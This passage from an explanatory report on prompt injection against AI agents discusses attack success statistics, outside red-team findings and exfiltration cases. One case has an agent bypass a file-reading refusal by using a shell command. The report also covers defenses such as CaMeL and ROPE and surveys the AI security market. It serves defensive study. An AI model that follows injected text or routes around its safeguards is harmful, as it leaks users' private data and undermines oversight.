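If attempts were independent, this would give 1 − 0.98^66.7, or about 74%, for 1,000 attempts, making persistence a nearly reliable attack. They are not independent, and the published figures show how far off the assumption can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an earlier Claude model, and the other rows come from the July card and VentureBeat's February article.

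| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

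The measured rate is lower every time because scenarios differ in difficulty. Early successes come from the easy scenarios, which leaves later attempts for those where the model is hard to fool. In the extreme case where every attack worked in 2 scenarios out of 100 and none worked in the other 98, an attacker would succeed in 2% of scenarios after either one attempt or 1,000. Opus 5 does not fit this extreme, because its rate in the July figures rose from 0.2% to 2.0% over 15 attempts, but its rate for 1,000 attempts could be well below 74%.

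It could also lie above 74%, because the formula assumes an attacker who draws attacks at random, whereas a person who sees why one attempt failed can write a better one. Shade's 90.93% against Opus 5 came from an attacker that had learned from earlier failures. However, each failed email to Maya gives her company another chance to notice the attack.

Attackers also don't need to target one person. If text planted on many web pages works 0.2% of the time and agents read it 10,000 times, the expected number of successes is 20. This is true even if the attempts aren't independent, but the successes might then cluster, with one planted text failing on every agent and another working on hundreds that run the same model with the same settings.

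### Tests by outsiders

The strongest challenge to the low figures concerns auto mode in Claude Code. A commissioned test found an attack success rate of 0.00% over 72 scenarios with ten runs each. But in August 2026 Johann Rehberger, who had earlier poisoned the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini, reported on his own site that an injection against Claude Code with Opus 5 worked 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) lists his post.

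These two results measure different things and can both be right. The commissioned test estimates how often a set of prepared attacks succeeds across many scenarios, and by the formula above its upper limit is about 4% of such scenarios. A researcher like Rehberger looks for one attack that works and then repeats it. The resulting rate measures how reliable the attack is once someone has found it, not how long the search took or how many other ideas failed. A small sample also leaves the rate uncertain. If 7 of 10 runs had succeeded, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

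Of the two results, Rehberger's matters more to a company deciding whether to let the agent run unattended, because an attacker needs only one working method and can keep using it until the developer finds out. The developer can then block that method, so a published attack may soon stop working. Rehberger's result therefore reveals little about the product's security several months later, but it is good evidence that the 72 scenarios had not covered what a skilled person would try.

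*FrontierBreach* is a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the filter described earlier. It uses long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and applies fixed rules to check whether the attacker stole data, installed ransomware or tampered with a system. Software generates the attacks from methods the company has seen in its threat research. PromptArmor says that these attacks succeed more often against every provider's leading models than those in other benchmarks, and that no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

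PromptArmor sells services for assessing the risks of AI products, so it benefits when models look vulnerable, much as a model's developer benefits when they look safe. High success rates are also the benchmark's main selling point, which gives its makers a reason to keep attacks that work and drop those that don't. Such a collection is good for finding weaknesses and checking whether a new model has fixed them. But Maya's company can't use it to estimate how often an ordinary malicious email would succeed, because the attacks aren't a random sample of what attackers really send.

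The long tasks fill a gap left by short tests, in which the agent reads only one poisoned page. An agent that works for hours may read hundreds of documents from untrusted sources. If each of 500 hostile documents independently had a 0.1% chance of steering the agent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would succeed. Real documents are rarely hostile, so the actual risk is far lower, but it still grows with the amount of outside text the agent reads and with how much the agent is allowed to do after reading it.

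## System designs that limit what injected text can do

Training and filters reduce the number of injections that work, but no test has shown that they reduce it to zero. Designers can also assume that some injections will work and limit what they can do. If an email takes control of Maya's assistant but the assistant cannot send files outside the company, the pump contract stays inside.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

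*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities an agent must have for an attacker to steal data through it: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak worked because Copilot had all three. Willison advises people never to combine them, especially when connecting tools from different makers, because those makers can't protect users from a combination they didn't design.

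Meta turned this idea into a broader rule for developers. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

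Ordinary office work can break both rules. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to answer Harlow's questions about the contract. The assistant has to read an outsider's email, open a private document and write to someone outside the company, which is the full trifecta. If she asks it to copy the delivery date from Harlow's email into the purchasing system, that task breaks only Meta's rule. The attacker can't steal the contract because nothing leaves the company, but an injection could still make the assistant cancel the order.

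An email assistant can follow Meta's rule by giving up any one of the properties. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The last option suits Maya best, since a purchasing assistant has to read mail from new suppliers. It also allows her original request, because Tom is a colleague.

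An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it could research suppliers on the web, then lose its outside connection before opening internal files. It has to lose the connection first because an attack that steals data must get from the untrusted text to the private data and then out again. An agent that can't send anything out may still give Maya a false summary, and Meta lists misinformation in the reply among the harms that the rule doesn't prevent.

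### Least privilege and sandboxes

The simplest way to keep an agent from misusing a capability is not to grant it. Security engineers call giving a program only the permissions its job requires least privilege. Maya's login lets her delete her whole mailbox, but an assistant that finds delivery dates only needs to read it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do.

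A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files an agent's programs can open and which servers they can contact. Ordinary software enforces these restrictions, so an injection can't talk its way past them. It can still look for something the restrictions allow, and Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, has collected several examples:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only a list of approved domains. The list included Anthropic's own service for developers, so an injection could make the agent upload files there to an account belonging to the attacker.
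- Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open a file of secret keys with its file-reading tools. The agent read the file with a shell command instead.
- Claude's chat assistant could open web addresses that the user had typed or that came from a search, but also links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter. By choosing links in order, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner.

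Anthropic fixed the last problem by no longer letting Claude follow links from the pages it fetched. In all three cases, the designers failed to list every way data could leave the system. Making that list is more manageable than recognizing every malicious sentence, but still difficult.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began reaching personal accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data. Injected text can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. Willison likes the design because no AI system has to judge each request, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was meant for people at higher risk and gives up some functions.

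### Asking a person first

An agent can keep a risky capability if someone approves each use. This works only if the person reads each request, and people stop reading when they get too many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would have approved them too, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

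Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, but the drop in refusals over a session fits the idea that repeated approval becomes a habit.

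Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result, and the comparison doesn't show how well the classifier handles an attacker who has studied it. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly clicking to approve commands, but doubts that it could stop an attack in which a software package's setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package.

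Asking fewer and more meaningful questions may help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably rejected many of those plans over quality, not safety, but the rejections suggest that people were reading. A company could therefore ask Maya to approve a whole task at the start, then interrupt her only for actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment to a new account.

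### Rules for each tool call

A company can also write its policy as code and have software check each tool call against it. Progent does this with a structured list of rules that allow or deny calls based on their inputs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of a policy that stops an agent from listing private code repositories. Maya's company might write a rule that lets the assistant send email only to colleagues and existing suppliers.

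Fixed rules need maintenance and rarely suit every task, so Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request and update it as the agent works. Xiang and colleagues criticize the update step because the model reads unrestricted text from outside. An attacker who can't break a rule may be able to use that text to get the model to change it.

CLAWGUARD avoids this by deriving its task rules before any tool runs and asking the user to confirm them. Zhao and colleagues reported that it stopped every attack in three tests of injected web pages and files. It was less successful with skill files, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads to learn a procedure, where it raised the share of attacks stopped from 56.67% to 86.67%. Malicious lines in a skill file are hard to tell from useful ones because the file is supposed to direct the agent.

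A rule about tool calls also can't distinguish a correct value from an incorrect one if it permits both. If Maya may email any existing supplier, an injection can still cause Harlow's prices to be sent to a competing supplier. To prevent that, the software has to track where the recipient's address came from.

### A planner that never reads the email

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. Untrusted text goes only to the quarantined model, which has no tools. If Maya wants a summary of Harlow's email, the quarantined model writes it and ordinary software stores it under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can then use that name to have the software display the summary without reading it.

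An injection in the email can therefore corrupt the summary but can't make the privileged model call another tool. A later paper on design patterns generalizes this approach: developers deliberately build agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. Willison (2025) recommends the paper in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

The split still leaves a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Suppose the privileged model plans to send a document to an address that the quarantined model finds in the email. An attacker can redirect the document without changing the plan, by injecting text that makes the quarantined model return the wrong address. The privileged model can't catch the error because it can't see the address it is using.

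### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control closes this gap by attaching labels to data and restricting where labeled data can go. An integrity label records how far to trust a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), FIDES, an agent design from 2025, enforces both kinds of label while the agent runs.

The labels have to carry over to anything computed from the data. As with merged memories, one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. For confidentiality, the result is open only to people who may read every input:

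readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2)

If Maya and Tom may read the contract, and Maya and the finance director may read the budget, then only Maya may read a summary of both. Software can apply this rule without analyzing the summary's content.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL system ("capabilities for machine learning") combines such labels with the two-model design. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program one step at a time, labels each value and checks each tool call against a policy.

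### One invoice through CaMeL

Suppose Maya types, "Harlow's accounts team needs a copy of the pump invoice. Send it to the address in their last email." The privileged model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools. It might write the following plan, adapted from an example in Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Harlow")
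address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the accounts team's address in [email]",
    output_schema=EmailAddress
)
invoice = get_file("pump-invoice.pdf")
send_email(
    recipient=address,
    subject="Pump invoice",
    attachment=invoice
)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the message without showing it to the privileged model. The quarantined model then reads the message and returns an address. The output schema requires something in the form of an email address, so the quarantined model can't return a paragraph of new instructions. The interpreter fetches the invoice next. By the time it reaches the last step, the labels might look like this:

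| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | Written by someone outside the company | No | Maya |
| address | Derived from the email | No | Maya |
| invoice | The company's own files | Yes | Maya, Tom and existing contacts at Harlow |
| subject | The plan, based on Maya's request | Yes | Anyone |

Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy with two conditions. Maya must have supplied the recipient's address or the company must already trust it, and the recipient must be allowed to read the invoice. If an attacker wrote the email and gave a new address, both conditions fail. The interpreter stops the call and can prompt Maya to approve the address.

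This check looks at the address's label and does not detect the attack itself. If Harlow's real accounts team had moved to a new address, the interpreter would stop that message too, because both addresses have the same label. If the address were already in the company's list of trusted contacts, the message would go out without a question. If Maya had typed the address herself, it would have counted as trusted from the start.

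The design can also help with confidentiality. Finding an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on Maya's own computer could do the quarantined work. The provider of the larger planning model would then receive her request but not her email.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark used in many of the earlier tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it needed more computing, using 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

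*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and tested five models on 949 attack cases each. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these fixed attacks are too weak to show how much CaMeL would help a strong model against a determined attacker.

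On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues think having to write the whole plan in advance hinders capable models less. The developer must also describe exactly what each tool returns, because the planning model has to write code to process the output before seeing any of it.

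CaMeL does much worse on other benchmarks. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that, with each of four older models, it completed none of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, which involve code repositories, shopping and daily life. In the earlier Amazon tests of disputed decisions, it completed 13.3%. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way, according to Xiang and colleagues, whereas AgentDyn's tasks were designed to require it. A high score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform as a general assistant.

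### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's main guarantee concerns control flow, meaning the choice and order of tool calls. Outside text can't add a step to the plan, so if the plan never deletes files, no email can make the assistant delete one. CaMeL also guarantees that each call satisfies the policy, as long as the labels are right. Both guarantees hold however the attack is worded, which no filter or trained model can offer, but several kinds of harm remain possible.

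The assistant may still give Maya a false summary, because the quarantined model that writes it reads the injection.

An attacker can also influence which permitted action the agent takes. Suppose the plan is to order from Harlow if the delivery date is before June 20, and otherwise from a competitor. The competitor can't make the assistant buy anything else, but it could get the order by planting a statement that Harlow's delivery will be delayed. Researchers call this branch steering. It doesn't violate the guarantee, because both orders were in the plan.

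A badly written policy can allow harmful actions and block useful ones. Xiang and colleagues examine a CaMeL policy for payments that requires the recipient to come from the user. It blocks the request "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com" if the account details are in the bill. But if a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers and look up the price online, a planted price can inflate the payment, because the policy doesn't check where the amount came from. The user and the company have to anticipate such cases when they write the policy.

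The labels can be wrong. Suppose a plan sets "send a copy to legal" to "no", then changes it to "yes" if the email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, the line that changes the value never runs, and the "no" keeps its trusted label even though the email determined it. Researchers found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind. They also found that when CaMeL retries a failed plan, the pattern of failures can reveal private information.

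### When one agent instructs another

Many companies now divide work among several agents, and protecting each one with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent that asked a second agent for job applicants' details and told a third to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to email an outsider.

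They also proved that the problem affects any system of this type with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's results on to another. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output. The data arrives as named values that the model can't see.

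Multi-CaMeL stopped all 949 attacks with each of the five models. Its completion rate on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's on average, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models. The proof covers agents arranged in a tree, where each takes instructions from only one other. Covering agents that share a memory or message one another freely would need further work.

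### ROPE: trusting a source the user named

CaMeL's payment policy blocks legitimate bills because it applies the same rule to every task. ROPE, which Ma and colleagues released in August 2026, chooses rules for each request. It lets the agent read outside text and change its plan, but checks where the important values come from before any action that changes something.

Before deployment, a developer lists the sensitive inputs of each tool, such as a payment's recipient, and gives each a default rule. When Maya makes a request, a language model called the router reads the request and trusted facts such as her contact list, but no outside text. It can adjust the rules for that task. While the agent works, ordinary software accepts a protected value only if it appears in one of three kinds of sources:

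- Maya's own request or account identity
- content from a source she named, if the platform has verified who sent it
- protected fields in her own records, such as past orders

The value must match in full. A trusted message that mentions "notevil.com" does not permit a connection to "evil.com".

For the invoice, the router would name Harlow's known email address as a source, because Maya said to use Harlow's last email. If the mail system verifies that the message came from that address, ROPE accepts the new accounts address in it. ROPE rejects the same text from an impostor, even if it is signed "Harlow". It can therefore allow the genuine change of address that CaMeL would have stopped. But it would also accept an attacker's address if someone had broken into Harlow's mailbox, and possibly if Harlow had forwarded a stranger's message.

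Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with other defenses on AgentDyn, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 60 tasks and 560 fixed attacks. PFI replaces untrusted text with placeholders, and DRIFT checks actions against an expected plan.

| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| PFI | 15.0% | 3.4% |
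| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

An automated attacker that kept revising its text had little more success against ROPE. PFI sometimes caused leaks by hiding text from the agent. In one task with no attack, the agent couldn't see the recipient's address, so it made one up and sent access keys there.

ROPE's result depended on pairing a strong router, Claude Opus 4.8, with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. When Gemini 3 Flash was the router, it loosened too many rules and 5.8% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when routers were forbidden to loosen the defaults, but the cheaper routers then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks. ROPE was also less secure on AgentDojo, where 3.7% to 4.6% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

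Ma and colleagues classified all 51 fixed attacks that got past ROPE across the two benchmarks. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, nearly all of them involving a phishing link, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient the user had approved. In the other seven, the user had told the agent to take a sensitive value from text that an attacker could write.

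There is also a proof that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches an input that ROPE guards by source. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, that its records stay clean, and that the developer has listed every dangerous input. The proof doesn't cover free text, such as the body of an email, or an inappropriate choice between two trusted values.

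ROPE also blocks some legitimate tasks. In one test, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, which ROPE treated as untrusted, so ROPE blocked the payment. Most of the tasks that ROPE blocked when there was no attack failed for this reason. A verified signature on the bill could help if the user had named the electricity company as a source.

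### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Choosing better sources for values doesn't help when the agent can't know its next action until it has read something. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argued in March 2026 that general-purpose agents need to change both their plans and their policies as they work. In one of their examples, an agent has to plot last week's sales, but the billing service replies that the old address for its data no longer exists, so the agent has to read new documentation and use a different address. In another, an agent has to fix failing software tests, and each error message determines which file it should open next.

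A plan can include branches for a few expected problems, but not for every possible error. Each branch also gives an attacker another path to steer the agent toward. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) nevertheless applies planning in advance to agents that operate a screen. Its planning model writes the whole program at the start, with loops and branches. A quarantined model then describes what screenshots show, and a separate check stops the program if the description seems to result from an attack.

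Xiang and colleagues would let the plan change, but restrict what the model that approves changes can see. That model would receive a structured record of the task and the proposed change, such as "replace the old billing address with this one", instead of the documentation page. It would decide only whether the change makes sense for Maya's request. The agent could also predict, before opening a page, whether that page should contain instructions. A setup guide should, but a customer review shouldn't, so the software could reject any instruction from a review.

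In another proposal, a language model writes a small checking program for each step. If the agent needs a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the right cell of a table. This would stop an injected paragraph, but an attacker who controls the page can still change the number.

These proposals have no test results, and using a model for security decisions rules out a complete formal guarantee. Restricting what the model sees removes most of the attacker's wording, but the proposed change may itself be the attack. Suppose a bug report tells a coding agent to install a package to reproduce the fault. A reviewer who sees only the package's name could approve the installation because it looks relevant, even if the package steals passwords. A human developer could make the same mistake.

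For such cases, a company can decide in advance that agents may not run code from the internet without explicit approval. The developer then has to judge one unfamiliar package instead of every command the agent runs. This makes better use of the developer's attention, but the developer still can't tell from the package's name alone whether it is safe.

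## Why so many AI security products protect runtime data

Designs like CaMeL require developers to build an agent around the defense. A company that already has an agent may prefer to buy a product that attaches to it. Zeltser and Yu list such products in the AI Defense Matrix Catalog, which places each one in the cells of their grid. Each cell pairs an asset class with a security function, such as protecting runtime data or detecting attacks on models.

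In mid-2026 the catalog listed 239 products. Almost half were in the cell for protecting runtime data, and more than a quarter of the 48 cells were empty.

### How the catalog counts products

Each match between a product and a cell counts as one coverage claim, so there can be more claims than products. Suppose a filter blocks injections in incoming email, raises an alarm about suspicious prompts and checks an assistant's plugins. It counts as three claims: protecting runtime data, detecting attacks on it, and protecting orchestration tools. Only 16 products in the catalog covered a single cell.

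Runtime data had 244 claims, more than orchestration tools (212), agent identities (142) or AI models (116). By function, protection had 312 claims, detection 302 and identification 202. Those three functions alone total 816 claims, or about 3.4 per product, so runtime data accounts for at most 30% of all claims.

The 244 claims come from far fewer than 244 products. In a guide for buyers, Zeltser says that more than a hundred products cover runtime data and that most guardrails combine protection with detection. If 115 products did both, they would account for 230 of the 244 claims.

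The catalog includes only products that customers can already use, at least in a public preview, and excludes products that use AI to protect ordinary computers or networks. Zeltser and Yu use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources. These checks can confirm that a company documents a capability, but not that it works well.

### New assets and established vendors

Zeltser's first explanation for the crowding is that runtime data is a new kind of asset. AI-generated code is still code, so companies that already checked code, such as Snyk and Semgrep, extended their products to cover it. BigID and Cyera did the same for training data, and Wiz and Tenable for AI platforms. These extensions left less room for startups. Prompts, retrieved passages and agent memory were less like anything established vendors already protected, so startups such as Lakera entered the market alongside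 large companies such as Palo Alto Networks.

This argument holds only if established vendors discourage newcomers, because the catalog counts a product the same way regardless of who makes it. It also doesn't explain why runtime data has more than twice as many claims as AI models, which Zeltser considers a new kind of asset too. A likely reason is that every company using AI has prompts to protect, but many use a provider's models and have no weights of their own to scan.

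Runtime data may also be more familiar to established vendors than the argument suggests. Zeltser's guide compares guardrails to data-loss prevention and to web application firewalls, which inspect requests sent to a website. Established companies have sold both for years. The *AI Security Startups Map*, a directory run by the guardrail vendor Prompt Security, classifies 148 of its 466 companies as older security vendors that moved into AI. If the newness of runtime data delayed established vendors, it did not delay them for long.

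### Work that software can do

Zeltser's second explanation is that products are concentrated in tasks that depend more on technology than on people. Yu had noticed in the older Cyber Defense Matrix that identifying and protecting assets depend most on technology, while detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering depend more on people. A filter can check Harlow's email in a fraction of a second, and no employee could read every email before the assistant does. But a person has to decide whether to call Harlow to warn it that its mailbox may have been hacked.

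This explanation fits the large gap between protection, with 312 claims, and recovery, which only two products cover. However, because it compares functions, not assets, it explains why more products protect runtime data than restore it, but not why more products protect runtime data than protect models.

Identification has a third fewer claims than detection, although the pattern also implies that it should have at least as many. The reason may be that vendors bundle detection with protection, since a filter that blocks a suspicious prompt can easily record it and raise an alarm too. Identification requires different software, which has to inventory every document store that a company's assistants use.

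### Other likely reasons

Three other reasons seem likely, but they are inferences from how the products work and how companies sell them, not findings from the catalog.

If all of an assistant's requests pass through one piece of software, that software can block injections, remove passwords, keep records and limit spending. Prompt Security's directory describes a product from AI Aramid that sits between a company's applications and every model they use, and combines a traffic gateway, threat blocking, automated attack tests and risk scores. A vendor that controls such software can keep adding features, each of which may count as another claim.

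Buyers also recognize this type of product because it resembles a web firewall. A security team that already runs one has people who know how to manage it, and perhaps a budget for another. However, SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a test plan for such products, notes that web firewalls match requests against fixed rules, while AI security products make probabilistic judgments about natural language. Buyers may therefore find the AI products less predictable than they expect.

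Finally, a first version costs little to build. A startup can place an open classifier such as PIGuard in front of a model and have something to demonstrate. Prompt Security's directory includes Principled Intelligence, which offers real-time guardrails and has raised $2 million, and AariaSec, which is funded by its founders and has three pilot customers but no revenue. Building a filter that works on a company's own contracts is much harder, as the tests of existing classifiers showed.

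### Whether runtime data is the most crowded class

Runtime data leads orchestration tools by only 32 claims, and about a third of all claims in the catalog are "secondary" or "adjacent", meaning they fall outside the product's main purpose. If those claims were spread evenly across categories, removing them would leave runtime data ahead, about 163 to 141. But if they made up 40% of the runtime claims and 25% of the orchestration claims, orchestration tools would lead, 159 to 146. The published totals don't show which split is closer to the truth.

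The ranking also depends on how Zeltser and Yu define the rows. They had widened the runtime row to include user prompts, interaction history and agent memory, so more products fit in it. Zeltser later widened the orchestration row too, adding AI coding tools by November 2026, so a new count could put that row first even if the market had not changed.

Observability and governance was the largest category in Prompt Security's *About this Map & Methodology* in June 2026, with 184 companies, compared with 154 in runtime guardrails. Later versions show the same order.

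| Prompt Security's map | June 8 | October 14 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 294 | 457 | 466 |
| Observability and governance | 184 (63%) | 298 (65%) | 304 (65%) |
| Runtime guardrails | 154 (52%) | 233 (51%) | 237 (51%) |

The two lists conflict less than they seem to, because governance is an activity and runtime data is an asset. Prompt Security's governance category covers software that finds a company's agents, tracks their behavior and keeps audit records. The matrix would spread those jobs over several rows and functions. A company can also appear in several categories, and in October the average was 2.7. Acuvity, for example, appears under governance, guardrails, posture management, browser security and gateways.

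The guardrails category also doesn't match the runtime row exactly. It includes AariaSec, although AariaSec's software stores only fingerprints of prompts and watches for unusual tool use. Some software that checks what employees type into chatbots is in the browser category instead.

About half of the companies on the map offer runtime guardrails, and almost half of the products in the catalog protect runtime data. These similar shares are better evidence of crowding than the narrow lead in claims, but the two counts are not fully independent because both rely heavily on what vendors say about themselves.

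The map grew by 163 companies between June and October, but at least half of that growth came from adding older companies. According to Prompt Security, the October version had 262 companies founded from 2023 to 2025, up from 177 in June. Those 85 additional companies already existed in June.

Other analysts define the market differently. Gartner's *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings* lists 22 products in a market that combines security testing, exposure management and runtime defense for AI applications that companies build themselves. Pingree's *The Convergence of AI and Data Security* counts well over 100 vendors and says that most address only a narrow part of the problem. That is compatible with Zeltser's finding that most products cover three or more cells, since three cells are only about 6% of the grid.

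### Acquisitions and funding

Large security companies have been buying AI security specialists. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight deals from an 18-month period in 2024 and 2025, and some of the prices it gives are estimates.

| Buyer | Company bought | Price | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Launch an AI line under its Prisma brand |
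| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Validate AI models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Add AI governance to its network platform |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Embed guardrails for models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Extend detection and response to AI |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitor the use of generative AI |
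| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Add defenses where models run |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Extend risk management to AI |

Forrester says the buyers wanted new products, expert staff and early customers. Above all, they wanted to avoid being "the only major player without an AI security story". That motive could quickly fill a market with products even if nobody knew which ones worked best.

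Prompt Security's map lists 4 acquisitions in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 20 so far in 2026. Proofpoint bought Acuvity in February 2026, and Fortinet had bought Virtue AI by August (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*). In November, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

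F5 returned to the market on December 4 with a plan to buy Zenity. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) reports that F5 plans to combine its own traffic inspection with Zenity's information about what agents are doing. F5 already had traffic defenses from its purchase of CalypsoAI, and it is paying nearly four times as much for Zenity. This suggests that F5 considers traffic inspection insufficient on its own, which would fit the weak results of filters that examine text without its context.

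Some acquirers come from outside the security industry. Anaconda, which distributes software for data science, bought Enkrypt AI in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that Anthropic had bought Opaque, a confidential computing company. If model developers and software platforms include such protection in their existing products, customers may have less reason to buy it separately.

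The largest deal, CrowdStrike's November agreement to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in stock, is harder to interpret. One aim, according to Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, is a larger role in securing AI agents. But Zscaler is mainly a network security company, so most of that price has little to do with runtime data.

Acquisitions help explain why a catalog can list many AI security products even though the field receives a small share of investment. Zeltser cites Mike Privette's analysis of three years of cybersecurity funding, in which AI security made up 9% of the deals but only 3% of the dollars. Those shares include products that use AI for ordinary security, so the shares for products that protect AI must be smaller. Privette thinks established companies are absorbing the field, as they did with cloud security.

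The 3% is hard to reconcile with the total in Software Strategies Blog (2025), which counted $8.5 billion raised by 175 AI security startups in 2024 and 2025. If that were 3% of cybersecurity funding, the whole industry would have raised about $283 billion, which is far too high. The two analyses must differ in which companies or deals they include.

Prompt Security's total of $14.9 billion includes all the money each company has disclosed, even if AI is a recent addition to its business. Upwind, a cloud security company that Prompt Security describes as having extended its platform to AI, contributes $430 million. The total was $7.5 billion in June, and much of the increase probably comes from adding more companies to the map.

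Investment continues, however. In September 2026, HiddenLayer raised $100 million for runtime security (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). The same day, AIR Security announced $50 million for what it calls a firewall for AI agents. The company evaluates agents' skills and plugins (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The matrix would mostly place these under orchestration tools.

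### The shortage of response and recovery products

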